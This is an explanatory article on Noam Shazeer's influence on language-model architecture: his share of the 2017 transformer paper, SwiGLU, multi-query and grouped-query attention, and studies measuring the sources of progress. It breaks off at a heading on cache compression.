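# Noam Shazeer's influence on the architecture of large language models

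## Noam Shazeer, the parts of a transformer, and how others rate his influence

Noam Shazeer is a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in most language models. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini, predict how a text will continue. Shazeer also introduced or co-introduced three parts used in later models. The SwiGLU feed-forward layer changes how a model processes each word, multi-query attention reduces the stored data a model must read back as it writes, and the sparse mixture-of-experts layer lets a model use only a fraction of its weights at a time. Colleagues and competitors rate his influence very highly, but the few studies that have tried to measure the sources of progress in language models give a more mixed picture.

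Shazeer joined Google in 2000. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, lists the search engine's spelling correction among his early projects there. Quartz (2026) reported that he left in 2021 with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, after Google decided not to pursue a chatbot the two had promoted inside the company. They founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology. He then led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. On 17 June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (a Reuters report) and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*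 (2026) confirm the move. His job there is to lead research on model architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

### One transformer block

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer updates these vectors repeatedly in a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention layer, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a transformer for translation, with one stack of six blocks to read the source sentence and a second stack of six to write the translation. The GPT models and most of their successors keep only the second stack, which writes the text.

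The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. In "Anna dropped the cup and it broke", the query for "it" might match the key for "cup" best, and the vector for "it" would then take in mostly the value of "cup". The formula is short:

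Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. The product QKᵀ holds a matching score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the numbers in a query and a key of length d_k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors give larger scores. Very large scores push softmax towards an all-or-nothing choice, where the gradients that training relies on almost vanish. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a workable range.

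A single set of weights can only produce one average, which blurs together relevant information from different places in the text. The 2017 design therefore runs eight attention heads side by side. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, and works with vectors of 64 numbers instead of the token's full 512. The layer joins the eight results end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix. Because eight times 64 is 512, the eight heads together take about as much computation as one full-width head.

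The feed-forward layer comes next. In the 2017 version it computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

which means that it widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and narrows the result to 512 again. Its two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights between them. The four matrices of an attention layer hold about 1 million, so roughly two thirds of the weights in such a block sit in the feed-forward layer. This is why a change to that layer, such as SwiGLU or a mixture of experts, affects so much of the model.

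During training, the whole text already exists, so a transformer can process every position at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues presented this as a main advantage over recurrent networks, the older design that reads a text step by step. The advantage disappears when the model writes, because it can't compute token 101 until it has produced token 100.

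The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In the 2017 base model, each block would store 1,024 numbers per token (eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each). For six blocks and 1,000 tokens, the cache would hold about 6 million numbers, and the model must read all of them again for every new token.

A chip can take longer to read numbers from memory than to calculate with them. When it multiplies two matrices of N rows and N columns, it does about N³ multiplications on 2N² numbers, so it uses each number N times. When it multiplies a matrix by a single vector, it does N² multiplications and uses each weight only once. Generating one token for one user requires this matrix-by-vector multiplication, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. The speed is then limited by memory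 bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in from memory. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately.

Shazeer has described his own approach in these terms. In a 2025 conversation with Jeff Dean on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he explained that arithmetic is cheap and that moving data is expensive. His three designs relate to this principle in different ways:

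- SwiGLU is a feed-forward layer in which one projection of the input, after passing through a smooth function named Swish, multiplies a second projection.
- Multi-query attention (MQA) gives every head its own queries but has all heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache.
- A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces one feed-forward layer with many sub-networks, the experts, and a small router activates only a few of them for each token.

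MQA follows the principle most directly. MoE mainly saves arithmetic but requires storing many more weights. The argument for SwiGLU is that it gives better predictions for the same amount of computation.

### His part in the 2017 paper

*Attention Is All You Need* has eight authors. A footnote on the first page gives them equal credit, states that they are listed in random order, and describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to evaluate the idea. Ashish Vaswani, with Illia Polosukhin, designed and implemented the first transformer models. Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention, and a position representation without trained parameters. He and Vaswani were both involved in almost every detail. Niki Parmar built and tested many variants, Llion Jones wrote the initial code and worked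 on efficient inference, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote the software that replaced Jones's code.

Shazeer's three contributions have not been equally influential. Scaled dot-product attention, the formula given above, adds division by √d_k to dot-product attention, which Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged already existed. The position representation is a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves that the model adds to each token's vector, because attention alone does not account for word order. It mattered less, since a learned alternative gave nearly identical results in the team's own tests and most later models use rotary encoding instead. Multi-head attention lasted longer, but Sebastian Raschka, who compares the architectures of openly released models, observes that it has largely given way to grouped-query attention, which descends from Shazeer's own later work, MQA.

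"Attention Is All You Need" compares the transformer with a mixture-of-experts translation system that Shazeer and others had published shortly before. On English to German, that system scored 26.03 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, using about 2.0 × 10¹⁹ training operations. The large transformer scored 28.4 using 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Mixture-of-experts models and transformers were rival approaches then, and engineers began to combine them routinely only later.

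### What colleagues and commentators think

Much of the recent praise comes from people with an interest in giving it. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, welcomed Shazeer by saying "His work on transformers, MoE, and efficient decoding have shaped modern AI", as quoted in Pokee AI's *Transformer Co-Inventor Shazeer Joins OpenAI, Erasing Google's $2.7B Bet*. Decoding is the step-by-step writing of text, so "efficient decoding" points to MQA and related work. Chen's list does not include SwiGLU. Chen is well placed to judge, but he was announcing a hire, and people don't compare contributors on such occasions. The same applies to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called Shazeer one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began. Google, which was losing him, thanked him for "meaningful contributions".

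Other honours and credits are harder to tie to particular designs. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reports that the US National Academy of Engineering elected him in early 2026 for the transformer paper. Reuters noted that he has been credited as a key figure in helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT, though he shared the leadership of Gemini with two others, and a model of that size takes a large team. Axios adds that laboratories value such researchers not only for the knowledge in their papers but also for their judgment about which ideas to pursue, their experience in running enormous experiments, and their ability to attract other scientists. That seems plausible, and if it is right, outsiders cannot check part of his influence. The 2017 footnote is still the strongest reason not to credit the transformer to one person, and Shazeer was among those who signed it.

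Raschka compares the architecture of GPT-2, from 2019, with those of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025, and finds them surprisingly similar. He names three changes, rotary position encoding, grouped-query attention and SwiGLU, calls them "minor refinements", and asks whether the field has seen groundbreaking changes or has only been polishing the same foundations. Two of the three go back to Shazeer. On this reading, Shazeer's work after 2017 refined the design more than it revolutionized it, though he also helped create the original design.

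Raschka treats MoE separately, as an older idea that saw a resurgence in 2025. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and he considers it much more efficient to run than Llama 3, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters. He cautions that data, training techniques and settings also differ between models, often without documentation, so a good model's use of a design does not prove that the design made it good. Wide adoption is evidence that many engineers found a part worth using, but it does not show how much the part helps.

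### Attempts to measure the sources of progress

Measuring how much a method helps requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a set of these at MIT for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They express the benefit of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of prediction error. A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same error as the old one with half the computation. They also let the gain vary with the amount of computation, since a method may help large models more than small ones.

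They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components one by one. Even after they allowed for the extra parameters that SwiGLU needs, it was 1.17 times as efficient as GELU, the activation function that GPT-2 used. This is a small gain, which saves about 15 per cent of the computation. Most of the other changes since 2017 also improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2 each.

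The gains from separate changes do not simply multiply. The team took a modern transformer and reversed four changes together (SwiGLU, the type and placement of normalization, rotary encoding and the learning-rate schedule). Based on the separate figures, efficiency should have fallen by a factor of 3.55. The team estimated the actual factor at 1.33 from fitted curves and 2.7 from a comparison of individual training runs. By either estimate, part of a component's apparent contribution in isolation disappears when the others are present, so the 1.17 for SwiGLU may overstate what it adds alongside them.

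The transformer itself brought a much larger gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes and found that the gap widened as training grew. Extrapolating their curves to the scale of 2017 gives the transformer a gain of about 77-fold. Extrapolating them to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a 352-fold gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold from all the innovations the team counted. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the switch to the transformer makes up 72 per cent of the total. The older and newer transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate, so nothing in these data suggests that SwiGLU's small gain grows in large models.

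This is the best quantitative support for a high estimate of Shazeer's influence, though it rests on work he shared with seven others. It is also a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 35,900. The transformer remains the largest single source under those changes, but the exact multiple is too uncertain to be given much weight.

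The same study provides much less evidence on the other two designs. The team did not test MoE, which is hard to train properly at such small sizes, and took a gain of 2 from other researchers' papers as a rough upper estimate. They add that newer ways of choosing the number of experts, which fall outside the period they studied, might make the gain grow with scale. The study does not cover MQA or grouped-query attention. Its measure counts only training operations, but the main benefit of sharing keys and values comes when the trained model generates text. A low score for MQA would therefore be almost no evidence of its value to a company that serves millions of users.

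*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), divides the credit differently. They took a published model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data produced a gain of 12.0, and better recipes 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that matter more at large scale.

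The two studies have different starting points, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with the MIT one, where one change of architecture dominates everything else. The first recipe in the podcast's series is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the series leaves out the largest item on the MIT list. Gundlach and colleagues, meanwhile, ran no experiments on data. Together, the results suggest that the transformer was a very large step and that later changes of architecture brought modest savings in training, at least in small models.

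SwiGLU contributes to the factor of 3.7, but it is bundled with new optimizers, normalization and many other changes, so nobody can isolate its share. Grouped-query attention does not show up in that figure, for the reason already given. The podcast also argues, though its experiment does not test this, that many model improvements helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable, because they removed the points at which training breaks down or becomes too slow. It counts MoE among the most important of these improvements. If that is right, small-scale experiments will tend to undervalue MoE.

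The leading laboratories rarely publish their own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models over time, a month after OpenAI had released its own curve. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems or act as an assistant. The loss falls over time at both companies. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. It has other shortcomings as a measure of Shazeer's influence. More computation, better data and better designs can all lower the loss, so the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.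 The curve also misses any design that only makes the finished model write faster, because such a design doesn't change the loss.

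## The SwiGLU feed-forward layer

Shazeer argued for SwiGLU using the same kind of loss measurements. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), a short paper he wrote alone, he replaced the first half of the feed-forward layer with a multiplication and compared how well the resulting models predicted text.

### How the layer works

The version of the original layer that he started from leaves out the bias terms of 2017:

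FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0)W₂

Here x is one token's vector, and the max function is known as ReLU. The SwiGLU layer has three matrices instead of two:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

1. The layer multiplies x by W and, separately, by V, which gives two widened vectors of equal length.
2. It passes each number z of the first vector through Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
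3. It multiplies the two vectors number by number, which is what the sign ⊗ means.
4. It multiplies the result by W₂ to bring it back to the token's original width.

Swish turns 2 into about 1.76 and −5 into about −0.03, so it resembles ReLU with a smooth bend. Suppose the second vector has a 3 in some position. If the first vector has a 2 there before Swish is applied, the product is about 5.3, and if it has a −5, the product is about −0.1. One projection of the token controls how much of another gets through, which is why engineers call this gating. In a ReLU layer, each hidden number depends on a single projection.

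SwiGLU combines two ideas from other researchers, the gated linear unit (GLU) and the Swish activation function. Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced GLU in 2016, in a convolutional language model, with a sigmoid as the gate. They also suggested leaving out the sigmoid, which gives a "bilinear" layer, and credited that idea to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. Prajit Ramachandran and colleagues proposed Swish in 2017. Shazeer put GLU and its variants into the transformer's feed-forward layer and compared them. Besides SwiGLU, he tried ReGLU, which uses ReLU in the gate, and GEGLU, which uses GELU. Like Swish, GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

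A third matrix of the same size would make the layer 50 per cent larger, and a larger layer usually predicts better whatever its design. Shazeer therefore cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With token vectors of 768 numbers, the old layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights, and the new one has 3 × 768 × 2,048, which is the same number. Computation also stays the same, because the layer uses each weight once per token.

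### What Shazeer measured

Shazeer used the base version of T5, a Google transformer with 12 layers to read text and 12 to write it. Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of web text for 524,288 training steps. On text held back from training, the ReLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.677, SwiGLU 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. SwiGLU's perplexity was therefore about 5.13, 4 per cent lower than ReLU's 5.35. Shazeer trained each design only once at full length, but he also made four shorter runs of each, whose log-perplexities had a standard deviation of at most 0.010. The gap between SwiGLU and ReLU is about four times that, but SwiGLU and GEGLU differ by only 0.003.

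SwiGLU's gain seems to come more from its gate than from the choice of activation function. Swish without a gate scored 1.683, slightly worse than ReLU. The bilinear layer, which has a gate but no activation function, scored 1.648, so multiplication alone produced about 70 per cent of SwiGLU's improvement. The bilinear layer is still nonlinear, because multiplying two projections of the same vector produces squares and products of its entries. This lets the layer respond to combinations of features.

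Shazeer then trained the models further on language tasks. SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.56 points on GLUE and 1.80 on SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and by 0.24 points in exact-match score on SQuAD, a question-answering test. The T5 team had earlier found that these scores vary between identical runs, with standard deviations of 0.235, 0.416 and 0.343 respectively. Only the SuperGLUE gain, at more than four standard deviations, is clearly larger than the noise. The GLUE gain is a little over two, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both of the scores being compared are noisy. The SQuAD gain is less than one. ReGLU had the best GLUE average and the bilinear layer had the highest exact-match score on SQuAD, so no design was best on every test.

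Shazeer offered no explanation. He attributed the success of these designs, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

### Later tests

A year later, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions. Most did not help, but SwiGLU and GEGLU improved results without slowing training. The table gives the final log-perplexities from both papers. The set-ups differ, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

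| Feed-forward layer | Shazeer (2020) | Fedus and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 1.814 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

The pattern is almost identical. Every gated layer beats every ungated one, the bilinear layer achieves most of the gain, and SwiGLU and GEGLU again differ by 0.003, this time in the opposite order. But the replication was not independent, because Shazeer is one of the paper's sixteen authors and the team ran its experiments in Mesh TensorFlow, a library he had helped write. Fedus and colleagues observed that the changes that worked tended to be either small or developed in that same code. Their task scores also need careful interpretation. SwiGLU raised the SuperGLUE average from 71.66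 to 76.00, but plain GELU reached 75.79 even though its log-perplexity was no better than ReLU's.

Teams using other codebases found smaller gains. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a study done to plan the open multilingual model BLOOM, compared the two layers. SwiGLU averaged 42.95 across a set of benchmarks, and GELU averaged 42.79. The researchers kept GELU because SwiGLU had run more slowly. They then traced most of the slowdown to the reduced hidden width of 5,456, which did not divide evenly into the units in which a GPU works, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains why Falcon's developers rejected SwiGLU. They saw no clear improvement on benchmarks, and SwiGLU doubles the intermediate values that the layer must keep in memory during training, which was a problem on chips with 40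 gigabytes of memory. They acknowledge that SwiGLU might have needed its own training settings, since they had used those of GPT-3.

These results are compatible with the MIT estimate of a 1.17-fold gain in training efficiency. An improvement of that size is measurable in the loss but can easily go unnoticed in a benchmark average.

### Why gating might help

In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, presented at ICML, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed that gating helps because it makes training converge faster. They studied a two-layer network through its neural tangent kernel, a matrix with one entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry is the dot product of the two examples' gradients, so it measures how much a weight change that helps with one example also affects the other. If the network is extremely wide, this matrix hardly changes during training, and its eigenvalues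 determine how quickly each component of the error shrinks.

The important quantity is the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. When κ is large, some components of the error vanish quickly while others linger. After t steps, the training loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to κ. Adding a gate changes the kernel K in a simple way:

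K̃ᵢⱼ ≈ Kᵢⱼ · (xᵢ · xⱼ)/d

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two inputs of d numbers each. For random inputs with variance 1, the extra factor is close to 1 when i and j are the same example and close to 0 when they are different. The gate therefore preserves the diagonal of the matrix and shrinks everything else, so training on one example interferes less with the others. For n examples, the condition number falls from the order of n/d to the order of n/d². The extra factor comes from the second projection and not from the activation function, which fits the good results of the bilinear layer.

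The theory also predicts that an ungated network will learn faster at first but that a gated one will later overtake it. Lyu and colleagues saw this in small networks trained on synthetic data and on images of handwritten digits. They also measured the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. In two kinds of image model and in GPT-2, gated and ungated versions with the same training loss had almost the same gap. Gating appears to help a model fit its training data sooner but to have little effect on how well what it learned carries over to new data.

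The proof is a long way from a working language model, since it assumes two layers, near-infinite width and random Gaussian inputs. It compares only ReLU with ReGLU, and it leaves the gated layer at full width, whereas Shazeer had cut his by a third. But the team also measured lower condition numbers in GPT-2 and an image transformer after adding gates, so the effect is not confined to the simplified case. Shazeer's own figures are weak evidence in the same direction. SwiGLU's lead over ReLU shrank from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 at the end, as one would expect if it mainly learns faster. Two points can't settle the matter, though, and neither comes from the early phase in which ReLU should be ahead.

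### Which models use it

SwiGLU spread slowly at first. Most large language models still used GELU when the BLOOM researchers published their comparison in October 2022. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, from April 2022, was an early exception, and the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists SwiGLU among PaLM's changes to the standard design. Meta's first LLaMA models followed. In *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and colleagues name PaLM as their inspiration and credit Shazeer with the function. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues report in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) that every expert in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, is a SwiGLU layer. *Prox* (July 2026) still described SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Such surveys can only count models whose developers publish the design.

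Developers who adopted SwiGLU did not always keep Shazeer's parameter matching. A ReLU layer is usually four times as wide as the token's vector, so a SwiGLU layer with the same number of parameters should be 8/3, or about 2.67, times as wide as the vector. LLaMA followed this rule, but PaLM kept the factor of four, which gave its feed-forward layer 50 per cent more weights than a matched one. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) gives the factor as 2.69 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3.5 for the 70-billion one. Mixtral's experts also use 3.5, so each has about 31 per cent more weights than a matched layer. The matching made Shazeer's comparison fair, but developers can choose whatever width runs well on their hardware.

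Wider use also revealed delays that Shazeer had not seen when he wrote that the new layers had "no apparent computational drawbacks". A standard implementation writes both widened vectors to the chip's main memory and reads them back before multiplying them. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the gating step and this memory traffic take between 9 and 37 per cent of the feed-forward layer's running time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The share is 30 per cent in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 9 per cent in one with 72 billion. Programmers can avoid much of the traffic by multiplying the vectors while they are still in the chip's fast local memory.

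Gating can also make very large models unstable, because the product of two large numbers is larger still. A footnote in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls the models' SwiGLU "unconventional" because it adds a residual connection and clamping, which cuts off values beyond a fixed limit. DeepSeek adopted clamping after sudden jumps in the loss disrupted the training of its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the team kept the ungated projection between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no product can exceed about 100 in size. This removed the extreme values and helped stabilize training without hurting performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps SwiGLU with a clamping threshold of 10 in all its blocks and also uses SwiGLU in the part of the model that processes images.

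Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, as Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) confirm for Gemma-7B in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*. This is hardly a rejection of Shazeer's design, since GEGLU comes from the same paper as SwiGLU and the two performed similarly in both sets of experiments. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 departs further by using squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest, with no second projection. ReGLU becomes the same function if its two projections are identical, so squared ReLU still involves some multiplication. Because of the squaring, doubling a positive input quadruples the output, an effect of scale that Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) point out in *Training nGPT*.

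Researchers are still revising the layer. *ParGLU* (November 2026) gates only part of it while keeping the same number of parameters as SwiGLU. In models with 75 million and 152 million parameters, it predicted text better than SwiGLU in all three training runs at each size. At 30 million parameters, it did better in only one of three runs and was slightly worse on average. These models are tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only about a billion tokens.

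## Multi-query attention and grouped-query attention

SwiGLU helps a model predict text better, whereas multi-query attention (MQA) is meant to make a finished model generate text faster. Shazeer proposed MQA the year before SwiGLU in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019), another short paper he wrote alone. He counted how many numbers a chip has to move for each calculation it does while generating text, and found that moving the keys and values of earlier tokens was the main problem.

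### Why multi-head attention slows generation

The analysis covers one attention layer and uses five quantities:

- n is the number of tokens in the text.
- d is the length of each token's vector.
- h is the number of attention heads.
- k is the length of one head's keys and values, which equals d/h.
- b is the number of texts the chip works on at the same time.

For every new token, the layer multiplies a vector by its weight matrices, which takes on the order of d² operations. Writing n tokens in each of b texts therefore takes about bnd² operations. The chip must read the d² weights at every step, but all b texts share that read, so the weights contribute nd² to the memory traffic. The KV cache holds up to nd numbers for each text. Reading all the caches at every step adds bn²d. Dividing the traffic by the operations gives the ratio

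n/d + 1/b

with constant factors left out. Shazeer noted that a chip's arithmetic can be a hundred times as fast as its memory, so the ratio has to be far below 1 for the arithmetic units to stay busy. In training, where the chip handles all positions at once, the ratio is 1/k + 1/(bn), or less than 0.01 for keys of 128 numbers and a large batch. In generation, it approaches 1 when the text is about as long as the vector is wide. Serving more users at once shrinks 1/b but does nothing about n/d.

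MQA reduces the n/d term by having all heads share one set of keys and values. The heads can still look for different things, because their queries remain separate. In Shazeer's code, the change amounts to deleting the letter h wherever it applies to keys and values. The cache shrinks by a factor of h, and the ratio becomes

1/d + n/(dh) + 1/b

where the small 1/d term comes from reading and writing the token vectors themselves. For a text of 1,024 tokens, vectors of 1,024 numbers and eight heads, the cache's contribution falls from 1 to 0.125.

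These formulas assume that n is no larger than d, but current models handle much longer texts. In a very long text, comparing queries with keys takes more arithmetic than multiplying by the weight matrices. The ratio then levels off near 1 under multi-head attention (MHA) and near 1/h under MQA, because all h heads use each key that the chip reads, so MQA's ratio is still lower by a factor of h.

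A recent model shows what this means in memory. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, describes a coding model from October 2026 with 33 billion parameters, 52 layers and 56 query heads. It uses grouped-query attention (GQA), the compromise described below, with eight sets of keys and values per layer. He puts its cache at 208 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), which corresponds to keys and values of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each:

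2 × 52 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 212,992 bytes = 208 KiB

The leading 2 counts the key and the value in each set. The table compares the model's actual design with what MHA and MQA would require. The last column lists the longest text the model accepts.

| Design | Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | 4,096 tokens | 524,288 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 56 | 1,456 KiB | 5.7 GiB | 728 GiB |
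| GQA (actual) | 8 | 208 KiB | 832 MiB | 104 GiB |
| MQA | 1 | 26 KiB | 104 MiB | 13 GiB |

At 2 bytes each, the model's weights take up about 66 gigabytes. Under MHA, the cache for a single text of maximum length would be almost twelve times as large as the model.

### What Shazeer measured

Shazeer tested MQA on English-to-German translation, using a transformer with 211 million parameters and eight heads. Sharing keys and values removes weights from the attention layers, so he widened the feed-forward layers from 4,096 to 5,440 to keep the parameter count the same. He then timed the models on a batch of 1,024 sequences, each with 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The decoder, which generates the translation, took 46 microseconds per token with MHA and 3.8 with MQA. This twelvefold speedup is larger than the eightfold reduction in cache size. Shazeer did not explain the difference,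 but his formula ignores constant factors and so can't predict exact speeds. Training time barely changed, as his analysis implied.

The loss in quality was small. BLEU on the development set fell from 26.7 to 26.5. On the test set, MQA scored 0.2 lower when the model chose the most likely token at each step, and 0.1 higher when it kept four candidate translations. In a separate experiment with language models of 192 million parameters, perplexity rose 1 per cent, from 29.9 to 30.2.

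Simpler ways to shrink the cache include using fewer heads or shorter keys and values. Shazeer trained four MHA models of this kind for each task, all with a cache as small as MQA's. Their BLEU scores ranged from 25.8 to 26.2 and their perplexities from 30.9 to 31.2, so all lost more quality than MQA did. This is the paper's best evidence for MQA, because it compares designs that need the same amount of memory.

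However, the models were small even for 2019, and Shazeer did not estimate how much results vary between identical runs. The texts were also only 128 tokens long. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, that makes n/d just 0.125, so the cache was a fairly mild problem in the timing tests. The experiments also don't show whether one set of keys and values is enough for a model that has to find information in a long document.

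### The compromise

Four years after Shazeer proposed multi-query attention (MQA), a team at Google Research found that it could make training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several T5-Large models with MQA from scratch. The loss spiked frequently during pretraining, and the finished models diverged as soon as the team fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs.

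Ainslie and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention (GQA) as an alternative. It divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. With a single group, it is the same as multi-query attention, and with as many groups as heads, it is the same as multi-head attention. Shazeer had proposed both, but he did not co-write the GQA paper. Ainslie and colleagues credit Markus Rabe with developing GQA independently and publishing code for it.

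"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" also showed how to convert an existing model, so that developers don't have to train a second one just for speed. The method averages the key matrices of all heads in a group into one, and likewise the value matrices, then continues pretraining for 5 per cent of the original number of steps. This took about 600 chip-days for T5-XXL, the largest model tested. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones. GQA performed reasonably well immediately after conversion, while MQA needed the extra training to be useful.

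The team then compared the models on five summarization datasets, a translation task and a question-answering task:

| Model | Time per sample (seconds) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, MHA | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL, MHA | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, MQA | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL, GQA with 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |

GQA kept almost all of MHA's quality and was more than five times as fast. Even with MQA, the large model was both faster and better than the small model with MHA, so a developer who needed speed would still have done better to share keys and values than to shrink the model.

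The team had three reasons to expect GQA to suit large models. Large models usually have more heads, so going down to a single set of keys and values is a more drastic cut for them. The cut is also less necessary, because the cache grows in proportion to the model's dimension while the weights and the arithmetic grow with its square. Finally, engineers split a large model across several chips, and with MQA every chip has to hold a copy of the one shared set. If eight chips each hold a different set instead, each chip stores no more than it would under MQA.

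The experiments have limits that matter for today's models. Ainslie and colleagues did not train a large GQA model from scratch, so the near-tie with MHA applies to a model first trained with MHA and then trained further with GQA. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that they call flawed. T5 also has separate stacks for processing input and generating output, unlike most current language models. The team expected GQA to have a greater advantage over MQA in models with a single stack but did not test this.

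### Which models use them

Google's PaLM, from 2022, was an early large model with MQA, and Shazeer co-wrote its paper with many others. Meta's first LLaMA models still used MHA. Meta then ran its own comparison for Llama 2 and, according to Raschka, also found that GQA performed about as well as MHA. Llama 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models all use GQA. The Allen Institute for AI kept MHA in its first OLMo 2 models but three months later used GQA in a version with 32 billion parameters.

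MQA has become less common, but it is still used where memory is very limited. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a model for phones and other small devices, uses it, as Raschka points out in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* (2026). The last 20 of the model's 35 layers also reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer instead of computing their own, which saves 2.7 gigabytes of memory on a text of 128,000 tokens.

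Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* provides the broadest count, covering the 138 models in his gallery in late 2026. GQA and its close relatives appear in 96 of them, or 70 per cent, and multi-head latent attention (MLA) in 36. Only four still use MHA, including GPT-2. The count is an imperfect measure of influence because it covers only published designs, puts MQA and GQA in the same category, and can include several versions of one model. Even so, the near-disappearance of MHA is too clear for his counting method to explain.

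### Compressing the cache

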